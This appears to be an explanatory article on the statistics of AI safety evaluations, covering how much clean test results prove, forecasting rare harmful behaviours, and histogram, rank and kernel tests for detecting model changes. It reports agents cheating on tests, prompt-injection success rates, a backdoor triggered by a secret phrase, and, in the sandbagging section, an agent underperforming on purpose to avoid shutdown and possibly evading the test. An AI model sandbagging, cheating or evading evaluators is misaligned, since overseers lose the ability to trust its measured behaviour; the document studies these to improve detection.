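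Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances a day would cheat at least once on 55% of days, if those chances are as tempting as the test scenarios.

The tracker's other results show why a single safety ranking would depend on how much weight each result gets. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% of the time against Carbon.

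### How much a clean result proves

The most harmful behaviours may be so rare that a test records none at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should change an evaluator's mind. If a model responds harmfully to a proportion $p$ of prompts and the prompts are independent, it gets through one prompt without harm with probability $1-p$, and through all $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. For an unsafe rate $p_u$ against an acceptable rate $p_s$, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

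$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't favour either harm rate. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would get a clean result 59.4% of the time and a model with the lower rate 77.1% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean result.

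Bringing the ratio down to 0.05 takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(0.999/0.9995)} \approx 5{,}987$$

prompts, or about 6,000, without a single harmful answer. For small rates, the required number is close to $-\ln\Lambda_0/(p_u-p_s)$, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
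| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.05 against half this rate | 595 | 5,987 | 59,911 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.01 against half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The first row needs half as many prompts as the second because the test doesn't have to distinguish the model from one that is harmful half as often. Kaur derives the ratio an evaluator should require from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts from even odds, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower.

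For more common harms, a clean result can be strong evidence. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.07 times as likely if the harm rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.5%. Kaur therefore argues that developers should state which harm rates their tests were large enough to rule out, and rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites by calculating their power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, reached 22.6% and 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough power. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and Kaur's assumed harm rates, so they don't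 rank the suites by quality. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Real benchmarks are weaker than these numbers suggest, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Developers rarely publish enough detail to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the card what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful. That share matters because users receive answers one at a time.

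The formula also applies to red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The two harm rates become the probabilities that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. If they are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 0.67. The popular attack success rate covers just one of the two probabilities, so it can't show how much evidence a failed attack provides. To estimate the probability of success against an unsafe model, an evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

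### Estimating rates too low to observe

A larger and more realistic sample is the most direct remedy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted cases of misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

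The correlation looks less impressive because simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor gave forecasts that were about as good overall. The simulation did better, however, on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Direct counting also has the limit that Kaur describes, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

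In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get around this limit by using the riskiest queries in a small test to extrapolate how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be. They estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A test with only one answer per query would usually record a query as harmless even if it produced a harmful answer one time in a thousand.

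The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, a straight line implies

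$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

for constants $C$ and $k$. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 has one above 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the formula shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten. It predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or 0.2%, and that one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%.

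Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since most forecasts were within one power of ten, some of the others must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the bell curve method did so 72% of the time, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

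The forecasts need much stronger assumptions than Kaur's calculation. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, which fails if attackers adapt, and the straight line must continue beyond the data. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one secret phrase would break the second assumption, since this misbehaviour could not be predicted from the ten riskiest ordinary queries. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, still far fewer queries than the billions a popular model receives.

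Importance sampling makes whole answers cheaper to study. The evaluator deliberately draws $N$ cases from a distribution $Q$ in which failures are common. To correct for this, she gives each failure $z$ the weight $P(z)/Q(z)$, where $P$ is the real distribution, and adds up the weights of the failures alone:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures } z}\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$ If a type of question makes up 1% of real use but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues learned from early failures which versions of a problem to draw more often, and in the best case needed 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a less safe variant of the model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

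Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare events occur using only the model's answers. They split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts lead to a severity above some level, and 10% of those also pass a higher level, then 1% of all prompts pass the higher level. At each stage they generate new prompts by modifying the worst ones so far. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, but these were for excessively long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power and are easy to measure. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

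Unlike extrapolation, these methods observe actual failures at the severity in question, but they can still miss kinds of failure that their sampling never reaches. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding any input that causes one. In the center's experiments, this approach had not done better than importance sampling.

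### What a total loses about order

A mean or total doesn't reflect the order of the scores, which can be evidence about why a model scored as it did. A model might get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them, or because it underperforms on purpose to avoid being retrained or withdrawn, which researchers call sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of this, in which an agent completes 50 tasks. On each task, the agent chooses one of five actions and gets a danger score from 0 to 90, with an average of 78.4 for the most dangerous action and 2.4 for the safest. The agent wants high scores, but the evaluators shut it down if its running total reaches a limit. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can act freely for a further period.

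The best strategy for such an agent is to sandbag. Under a lenient limit, it usually starts with the most dangerous action and becomes more careful as its total rises. An incapable agent takes the safest action every time. For that agent, tasks are independent and have the same odds, so every ordering of the same scores is equally likely.

A simplified version shows how much the order of scores can matter. Suppose a sandbagging agent takes the most dangerous action on the first two tasks and the safest on the other 48. The most dangerous action scores 90 with probability 75% and 0 with probability 1%, while the safest scores 90 with probability 1% and 0 with probability 95%. Two scores of 90 and 48 zeros total 180 in any order. If the two 90s come first, the result is 75<sup>2</sup>, or 5,625, times as likely from the sandbagging agent as from the incapable one. If the 48 zeros come first,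 it is about 9,000 times as likely from the incapable agent.

Dyer and colleagues computed this likelihood ratio for the agent's full strategy and tested it on 10,000 simulated score sequences of each type. With a limit of 500, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly, however long the free period that followed. With a limit of 200, it became less reliable as the free period grew. With a limit of 100 and a free period of 100 tasks, it was almost useless. A strict limit forces the sandbagging agent to take the safest action nearly all the time, so its scores have almost the same distribution as those of an agent that can only take that action.

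The experiment doesn't show how much the order helps, because Dyer and colleagues didn't compare their test with one that uses only the total. In the lenient setting, the total might be enough, since an incapable agent averages only 120 points over 50 tasks and a sandbagging agent can score much higher. The test also requires the evaluator to know exactly how each agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in a way that evades it. They suggest hiding from the agent how strict the limit is or how much freedom it will have afterwards, which would make it less careful and easier to detect.

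## Histograms and rank comparisons

A histogram can show how scores are spread across transcripts, which an average can't show. It divides the possible scores into bins and counts the transcripts in each.

### From scores to a comparison

To compare two models with histograms, an evaluator first chooses an axis, which is a number recorded for each transcript, such as its deception score. She then sets the bins, counts each model's transcripts in the same bins, and reduces the two rows of counts to one statistic.

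Four statistics are common. Suppose each model has $n$ transcripts, with $a_j$ of the first model's and $b_j$ of the second's in bin $j$. The chi-squared statistic is then

$$\chi^2=\sum_j\frac{(a_j-b_j)^2}{a_j+b_j}.$$

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gives the general form of the chi-squared test for samples of unequal size, which compares each bin's count with the count expected if both samples had the same distribution. The test's threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of bins minus one. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' shares in each bin, and half of it is the total variation distance.

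The other two statistics use cumulative shares. If $F_A(j)$ is the share of Model A's transcripts in bin $j$ or lower, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic is

$$D=\max_j|F_A(j)-F_B(j)|.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative histograms, which is the largest difference in pass rates that any choice of threshold could produce. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, multiplies the size of each cumulative gap by the distance to the next bin and adds up the results. It equals the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one histogram into the other.

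### The axis matters more than the number of dimensions

Suppose an evaluator has 500 transcripts from each of Models A and B, all from different scenarios, and the counts match the true percentages exactly. The joint table of the two flags gives a very large chi-squared:

| Flags in the transcript | Model A | Model B | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and sabotage | 5 | 50 | 36.8 |
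| Deception only | 45 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Sabotage only | 45 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Neither | 405 | 450 | 2.4 |

The chi-squared total is about 129 on 3 degrees of freedom, far above the 7.8 threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. But separate histograms of each flag show no difference between the models, because each flag appears in 50 of each model's 500 transcripts.

It would be easy to conclude that the evaluator needs two dimensions, but one is enough if she chooses the right axis:

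| Axis | Counts for Model A | Counts for Model B | Chi-squared | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception flag (no, yes) | 450, 50 | 450, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Any flag (no, yes) | 405, 95 | 450, 50 | 16.3 | 0.09 |
| Number of flags (0, 1, 2) | 405, 90, 5 | 450, 0, 50 | 129.2 | 0.18 |
| Joint table (four cells) | 5, 45, 45, 405 | 50, 0, 0, 450 | 129.2 | 0.18 |

The number of flags keeps the whole difference between the two models, although its average is the same for both. A test on this count is slightly more sensitive than one on the joint table, because the same chi-squared value has to pass a lower threshold of 6.0.

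A histogram of totals often shows when behaviours have started to occur together, because high and low totals both become more common. Here the variance of the number of flags doubles, from 0.18 to 0.36. The method can fail if some pairs of behaviours occur together more often after an update and others less often, since the two effects can cancel. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI models, codes four behaviours as 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high, and adds them to get a total from 0 to 8.

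### Which statistics use the order of the bins

Chi-squared and L1 ignore the order of the bins, so shuffling the bins doesn't change their values. The K-S statistic uses the order but not the distances between scores, and the Wasserstein distance uses both.

Suppose one update moves 10% of transcripts from a score of 1 to 2, and another moves 10% from 1 to 10. Both updates give an L1 distance of 0.2 and a K-S statistic of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so it is the only one of the three that reflects how much worse the transcripts became.

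That advantage depends on whether the scores are evenly spaced. The Wasserstein distance treats a move from 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 9 to 10, although the judge's rubric may describe a small lapse in one case and a catastrophe in the other. *Beyond Small Talk* states the same assumption about its total, which treats low, medium and high as equally spaced. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which studies automated safety audits, avoids this assumption by treating judge scores as ordered labels and fitting a separate ordinal logistic model to each of three behaviours. In its usual form, such a model estimates how a change in the test affects the odds of scoring above each level, without assuming that the levels are equally far apart.

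Using the order of the values helps most when many small changes point in the same direction, and less when they point in opposite directions. For example, 81% of Model A's transcripts and 90% of Model B's have no flags, while 99% and 90% have at most one. The two cumulative gaps are both 9 percentage points but have opposite signs. The K-S statistic is the largest gap regardless of sign, so it is 0.09, just above the textbook threshold of 0.086. That threshold assumes that scores hardly ever tie, so it is too strict for an axis with three values. A permutation test would put the threshold at roughly 0.045.

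The Mann-Whitney U test also uses only the order of the scores. It measures how often a random transcript from one model scores higher than one from the other. A transcript from A has more flags than one from B 17.1% of the time, and fewer 9.9% of the time. With 500 transcripts from each model, the test would show a significant difference in B's favour, even though B combines deception with sabotage ten times as often as A. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) runs K-S tests alongside Mann-Whitney tests to account for the shape of the distribution as well as the ordering.

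*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) similarly uses different statistics to compare people's opinions with simulated ones: a permutation test on the average difference to look for shifts in one direction, and a chi-squared test to look for differences in shape or spread. A safety evaluator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run both, if she corrects for running two tests.

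### How wide the bins should be

Wide bins can hide a difference, and narrow bins leave too few transcripts in each to show one. Suppose a judge scores deception from 1 to 100, and the old model gets every score equally often. After an update, each score up to 50 is a fifth rarer and each score above 50 is a fifth more common. With 500 transcripts per model and a 5% false-alarm rate, the power of the chi-squared test depends heavily on the bins:

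| Number of equal bins | Expected transcripts per bin and model | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 to 300 | 89% |
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 57% |
| 100 | 4 to 6 | 18% |

All three versions contain the same difference, but each extra bin adds random variation to the statistic, so the threshold has to rise from 3.8 with two bins to 123 with a hundred. The textbook threshold also becomes unreliable when bins are nearly empty, and a common rule of thumb is that each bin should have an expected count of at least five transcripts. A permutation test can give a correct threshold for sparser bins, but it can't restore the lost power.

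Two bins work well here only because the boundary is in the right place. If the update instead made scores from 26 to 75 rarer and the extremes more common, half of the transcripts would still score 50 or lower. The two-bin test would then be no more likely to report a difference than if nothing had changed, while a ten-bin test could still detect the change.

The K-S test avoids the choice of bin boundaries because it checks every possible boundary and uses a higher threshold to compensate. In the original example, its power is about 80%, close to that of the best two bins. For chi-squared, a sensible approach is to set the boundaries so that each bin holds an equal share of the reference model's transcripts. The evaluator should set them before she sees the new model's scores. If she tries several sets of bins and reports the most striking result, the false-alarm rate will be higher than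 she states.

### Why joint histograms run out of data

The four-cell table worked because it had so few cells. A judge that scores 37 behaviours from 1 to 5 can produce 5<sup>37</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, combinations of scores. Many harmless transcripts may share the lowest score on every behaviour, but most of the others will each have a unique combination.

In the extreme case, no two of the 1,000 rows from the two models are the same. Each occupied cell then contains one transcript and contributes exactly 1 to chi-squared, whichever model it came from. The total is therefore 1,000 whether the models are identical or have nothing in common. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the total, so a permutation test could never detect a difference. The L1 distance has the same problem, since it takes its maximum value of 2 in both cases.

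If each histogram cell needs an expected count of five transcripts, 500 transcripts per model are enough for at most 100 cells. That allows six yes/no flags (64 cells) or two behaviours scored on a five-point scale (25 cells), but not three such behaviours (125 cells).

Scientists who work with simulations also have difficulty with multidimensional data. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes how they simulate many observations under each of two theories, build a histogram for each, and estimate the likelihood ratio by dividing the histograms' heights at the observed value. When an observation consists of many numbers, the histograms would need too many simulations, so scientists first reduce it to a few numbers, by hand or with a learned formula. Physicists used histograms this way in the discovery of the Higgs boson.

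The choice of reduction also mattered a great deal in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. They altered sets of images, for example by adding noise or removing most pictures of one class, and compared ways of detecting the change. The best approach compared the outputs of a classifier they had already trained to recognise what the images showed. They acknowledge that any reduction can hide a change, but expect this to be rare when nobody is trying to evade the test. This is less reassuring in safety testing, where a model or its provider might have a reason to evade the test.

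### Separate histograms with a correction

An evaluator can make a separate histogram for each behaviour instead of one joint histogram. With 37 tests, she needs to limit the chance that any of them gives a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by requiring each test to reach a p-value of 0.05/37, or about 0.00135. This works however the behaviours are related. However, detecting a change in one average with 80% power then takes about 2.1 times as many transcripts as a single uncorrected test.

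The Holm-Bonferroni method gives the same protection with slightly more power. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by 37, the next with 5% divided by 36, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) applies this correction to separate measures of a model's behaviour before and after further training. It also uses equivalence tests, in which a rate counts as about the same only if the data rule out both a rise and a fall of 5 percentage points or more. Passing such a test is better evidence of stability than failing to find a difference.

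Fisher's method combines weak evidence from several tests. It adds up the logarithms of $k$ p-values:

$$\Psi=-2\sum_{i=1}^k\ln p_i,$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.06 give a combined p-value of about 0.01, whereas Bonferroni would report nothing. However, the calculation assumes independent tests. If the three behaviours are near-synonyms, such as deception, dishonesty and misleading claims, the evaluator has counted one weak result three times. She can avoid this by shuffling whole transcripts, with all their scores attached, and recomputing $\Psi$ after each shuffle. The threshold then takes account of the relationships between the scores.

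With a large enough sample, separate histograms detect any change in the distribution of a single behaviour and show which behaviour changed. They do not detect changes in how behaviours occur together. Models A and B have identical histograms for every behaviour, so no correction can make this method distinguish them.

An evaluator could add a four-cell table for each pair of flags. There are 666 pairs among 37 behaviours, so the Bonferroni threshold for each table's chi-squared rises from 7.8 to about 21.7. The difference between A and B would still easily exceed it. A permutation test would need more shuffles, because its smallest possible p-value after $R$ shuffles is $1/(R+1)$. A thousand shuffles are enough for 37 tests, but 666 tests need more than 13,000. Tables of pairs still miss patterns that appear only across three or more behaviours, and there are 7,770 groups of three.

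### Detecting a changed model from its text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used separate distributions to detect whether a company had replaced the model behind an API. They had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each model. They measured simple features of every text, including length, emotional tone and variety of words, and compared the distributions with K-S tests.

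As a check, each model's output was split in half and the halves were compared on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, in this case GPT-2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistics for these comparisons were between 0.008 and 0.015, and none was significant. Statistics for pairs of different models ranged from 0.18 to 0.52.

Dima and colleagues also tested smaller changes by mixing texts from two models. They started with texts from one model, replaced a fixed percentage at a time with texts from its successor, and compared neighbouring mixtures. With 22,000 texts in each mixture, the tests reported a difference in the following shares of the comparisons:

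| Axis or method | 5% replaced | 3% replaced | 2% replaced | 1% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Emotional tone (VADER score) | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| All features separately, with Bonferroni | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint K-S test on three features | 5% | not computed | not computed | not computed |

The joint test of word count, emotional tone and word variety did far worse than word count alone. A test on a single axis, constructed automatically from all the features, detected none of the 5% changes. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did nearly as well as the best single feature, and an evaluator could use them without knowing in advance which feature is best.

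If two mixtures of texts from the same two models differ in a share $\delta$ of their texts, their cumulative distributions differ by $\delta$ times the gap between the distributions of the two pure models. For perplexity, the largest gap was 0.365, so replacing 5% of the texts should produce a K-S statistic of about 0.018. Dima and colleagues measured 0.017 and 0.020. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 0.013, so the smallest change that exceeds it is replacing about 3.5% of the texts.

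The table probably makes the limits look sharper than they would be in practice. With independent samples, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should report a difference in around 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. Most features gave exactly 0% for small changes, which suggests that neighbouring mixtures shared most of their texts. With fresh samples, the detection rate would fall gradually as the changes got smaller. Dima and colleagues also misinterpret the p-value as the probability that the two models are the same, when it is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if they are the same.

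A detected difference can reveal little about its cause. In a further experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions. They then told it to ignore what followed and added a line describing it as the "darkest and saddest" model. The average tone fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the line described the "brightest and happiest" model instead, the tone also fell, to 0.48. The K-S test detected both changes with p-values below 10<sup>−24</sup>, but an auditor who saw only those p-values could not tell what the added lines said. Word count is even less directly related to safety than tone, because a model can become more deceptive without writing longer answers.

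### Ranking each response within its prompt

Pooling texts from different prompts can also hide a change in the model, because answers to a request for a poem vary more than answers to a factual question. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) remove this variation by comparing each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

An auditor has a trusted reference copy of a model and wants to know whether an API serves the same model. She sends each of 100 prompts to the API once and to the reference model 100 times, then gives every response a log-rank score. At each point in the response, she ranks the possible next tokens from most to least probable according to the reference model and finds the rank of the token that appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a response made up entirely of the most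 probable tokens scores zero.

Next, she calculates the share of the 100 reference responses that score lower than the API's response, breaking ties at random. If 97 of them do, the response has a rank of 0.97. When the API serves the reference model, its response is another draw from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to 1 is about equally likely. This holds for both poems and factual questions, so she can pool the ranks. If the API serves a different model, the ranks may cluster at one end or in the middle.

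To test whether the ranks are uniform, she sorts them from $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$ and computes the Cramér-von Mises statistic:

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

The Cramér–von Mises statistic, $\omega^2$, compares each rank with its position in an even spread. It adds up the squared gaps, while the K-S statistic takes only the largest gap. If 100 ranks were spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, $\omega^2$ would be about 1.3, well above the 5% threshold of 0.46.

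Zhu and colleagues tested the method on APIs that secretly send some requests to an altered model. The table gives each test's power, averaged over shares of altered requests from 0% to 100%. Gao and colleagues developed the kernel test, which is used here with the same number of API requests. The pooled K-S test uses the same responses and log-rank scores as the rank test, but pools them across prompts before comparing them.

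| Altered model | Rank test | Kernel test | Pooled K-S test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral compressed to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mistral compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

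The comparison with the pooled K-S test is the most informative, because both tests start from the same data. For Gemma at 4 bits, ranking within prompts raises the average power from 0.02 to 0.39. Part of the gain comes from a better threshold. When the API served the reference model, the pooled test reported a difference in at most 0.4% of trials, far below the intended 5%. This test used the same prompts on both sides, so the two samples were more alike than the standard threshold assumes.

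Neither the rank test nor the kernel test could reliably detect 8-bit compression of Gemma or Mistral. A test that only raised false alarms at its permitted rate would have an average power of 0.05. The hidden jailbreak prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety rules, was much easier to detect, even though the auditor sent ordinary user requests and looked at no more than 30 tokens of each answer.

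The rank test was also less sensitive to irrelevant formatting. When Zhu and colleagues audited real providers, the kernel test flagged one Mistral service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the kernel test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

Log-rank can still miss important changes, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may be equally predictable. Zhu and colleagues chose it from five candidate scores by checking which best separated original models from altered ones. They then tested it on the same three models and many of the same kinds of alteration, so the results may be somewhat better than an auditor would get with an unfamiliar model. The test detected fine-tuning on harmless instructions as well as harmful ones.

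An evaluator more interested in safety could replace log-rank with a judge's score for deception. The rank would then show whether the new model's answer was more deceptive than the reference model's usual answers to the same prompt. The evaluator would need a hundred reference transcripts per scenario, which is practical for short answers but takes a lot of compute for long agent runs. They would also examine only one behaviour at a time, so they would miss the difference between Models A and B unless they ranked the number of flags.

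Even a simple average can outperform these methods if the axis is sensitive enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) request one output token at a time and compare the average log-probabilities that the API reports for possible tokens. This detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods, but it works only if the API discloses those probabilities.

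## Kernel methods

A joint histogram has too few transcripts in each cell because it treats any two transcripts as either identical or unrelated. If a judge scores 37 behaviours, two transcripts that differ on only one fall into different cells, just as they would if they differed on all 37. A kernel is a function that assigns each pair of transcripts a similarity based on their scores, so near matches can count too. Kernel tests use these similarities to check whether transcripts from the same model are more alike than transcripts from different models.

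### From similarities to a distance

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two random results from one model, $Y$ and $Y'$ two random results from another, and $k$ the kernel. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each model, and the third is twice the average similarity between the models. If both models have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

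An evaluator with $n$ results from each model estimates this by averaging over the pairs she has:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(x_i,x_j)+k(y_i,y_j)\big]-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first sum leaves out comparisons of a result with itself, which would inflate the similarity within each model. When nothing has changed, the estimate varies around zero and can be slightly negative.

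A permutation test sets the threshold. With 500 transcripts from each of two models, the test calculates the similarities of all 499,500 pairs once and reuses them each time it shuffles the model labels.

Models A and B have the same rates of deception and sabotage but combine them differently. On yes/no flags, the linear kernel counts the flags marked yes in both transcripts, so using it to compare the models compares only their rates and shows no difference. The exact-match kernel is 1 if both transcripts have the same combination of flags and 0 otherwise, so it can be used to distinguish the models.

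| Kernel | Average within A | Average within B | Average between A and B | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0.6724 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.0324 |

If 500 transcripts from each model match the true percentages exactly, the exact-match estimate is 0.031. The threshold from shuffling is about 0.002, so the test easily detects the difference. The linear estimate is slightly below zero.

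### What a kernel leaves out

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features $\phi$, which are numbers computed from each result. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the two models' average features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)]\big\|^2.$$

The linear kernel uses the scores themselves as features, so it compares only average scores. The exact-match kernel has one feature for every possible row of scores, so it compares the probabilities of all rows. Models A and B differ by 9 percentage points in the probability of each of four rows, so the squared distance between them under the exact-match kernel is 4 × 0.09<sup>2</sup> = 0.0324.

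Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The exact-match kernel has this property for a table of flags. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes that the Gaussian and Laplace kernels have it for numerical data. With enough data, a test with a characteristic kernel detects any difference between the distributions, but it may need far more data than an evaluator can collect.

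Suppose the judge also records 38 other flags, each appearing independently in 10% of both models' transcripts. The next table adds a third kernel, which squares the number of shared flags. Its features reflect how often each flag occurs and how often each pair occurs together. "Noise" means the standard deviation of the estimate when nothing has changed, with 500 transcripts per model.

| Kernel | Squared MMD with 2 flags | Squared MMD with 40 flags |
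|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Shared flags, squared | 0.0162 (13 times the noise) | 0.0162 (2.4 times the noise) |
| Exact match | 0.0324 (32 times the noise) | 0.000017 (0.2 times the noise) |

With 40 flags, two transcripts match exactly only if they also agree on all 38 unrelated flags, which happens about once in 1,900 pairs. The exact-match kernel would need almost 8,000 transcripts per model to detect the change as clearly as the squared kernel does with 500. The squared kernel does better here because the change affects a pair of flags, but it is not characteristic, because it misses changes that appear only in combinations of three or more flags.

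### Choosing a bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel lies between these extremes. It gives two rows of scores the similarity

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

where $\|x-y\|$ is the distance between the rows. The bandwidth $\gamma$ determines how far apart two rows can be and still count as similar.

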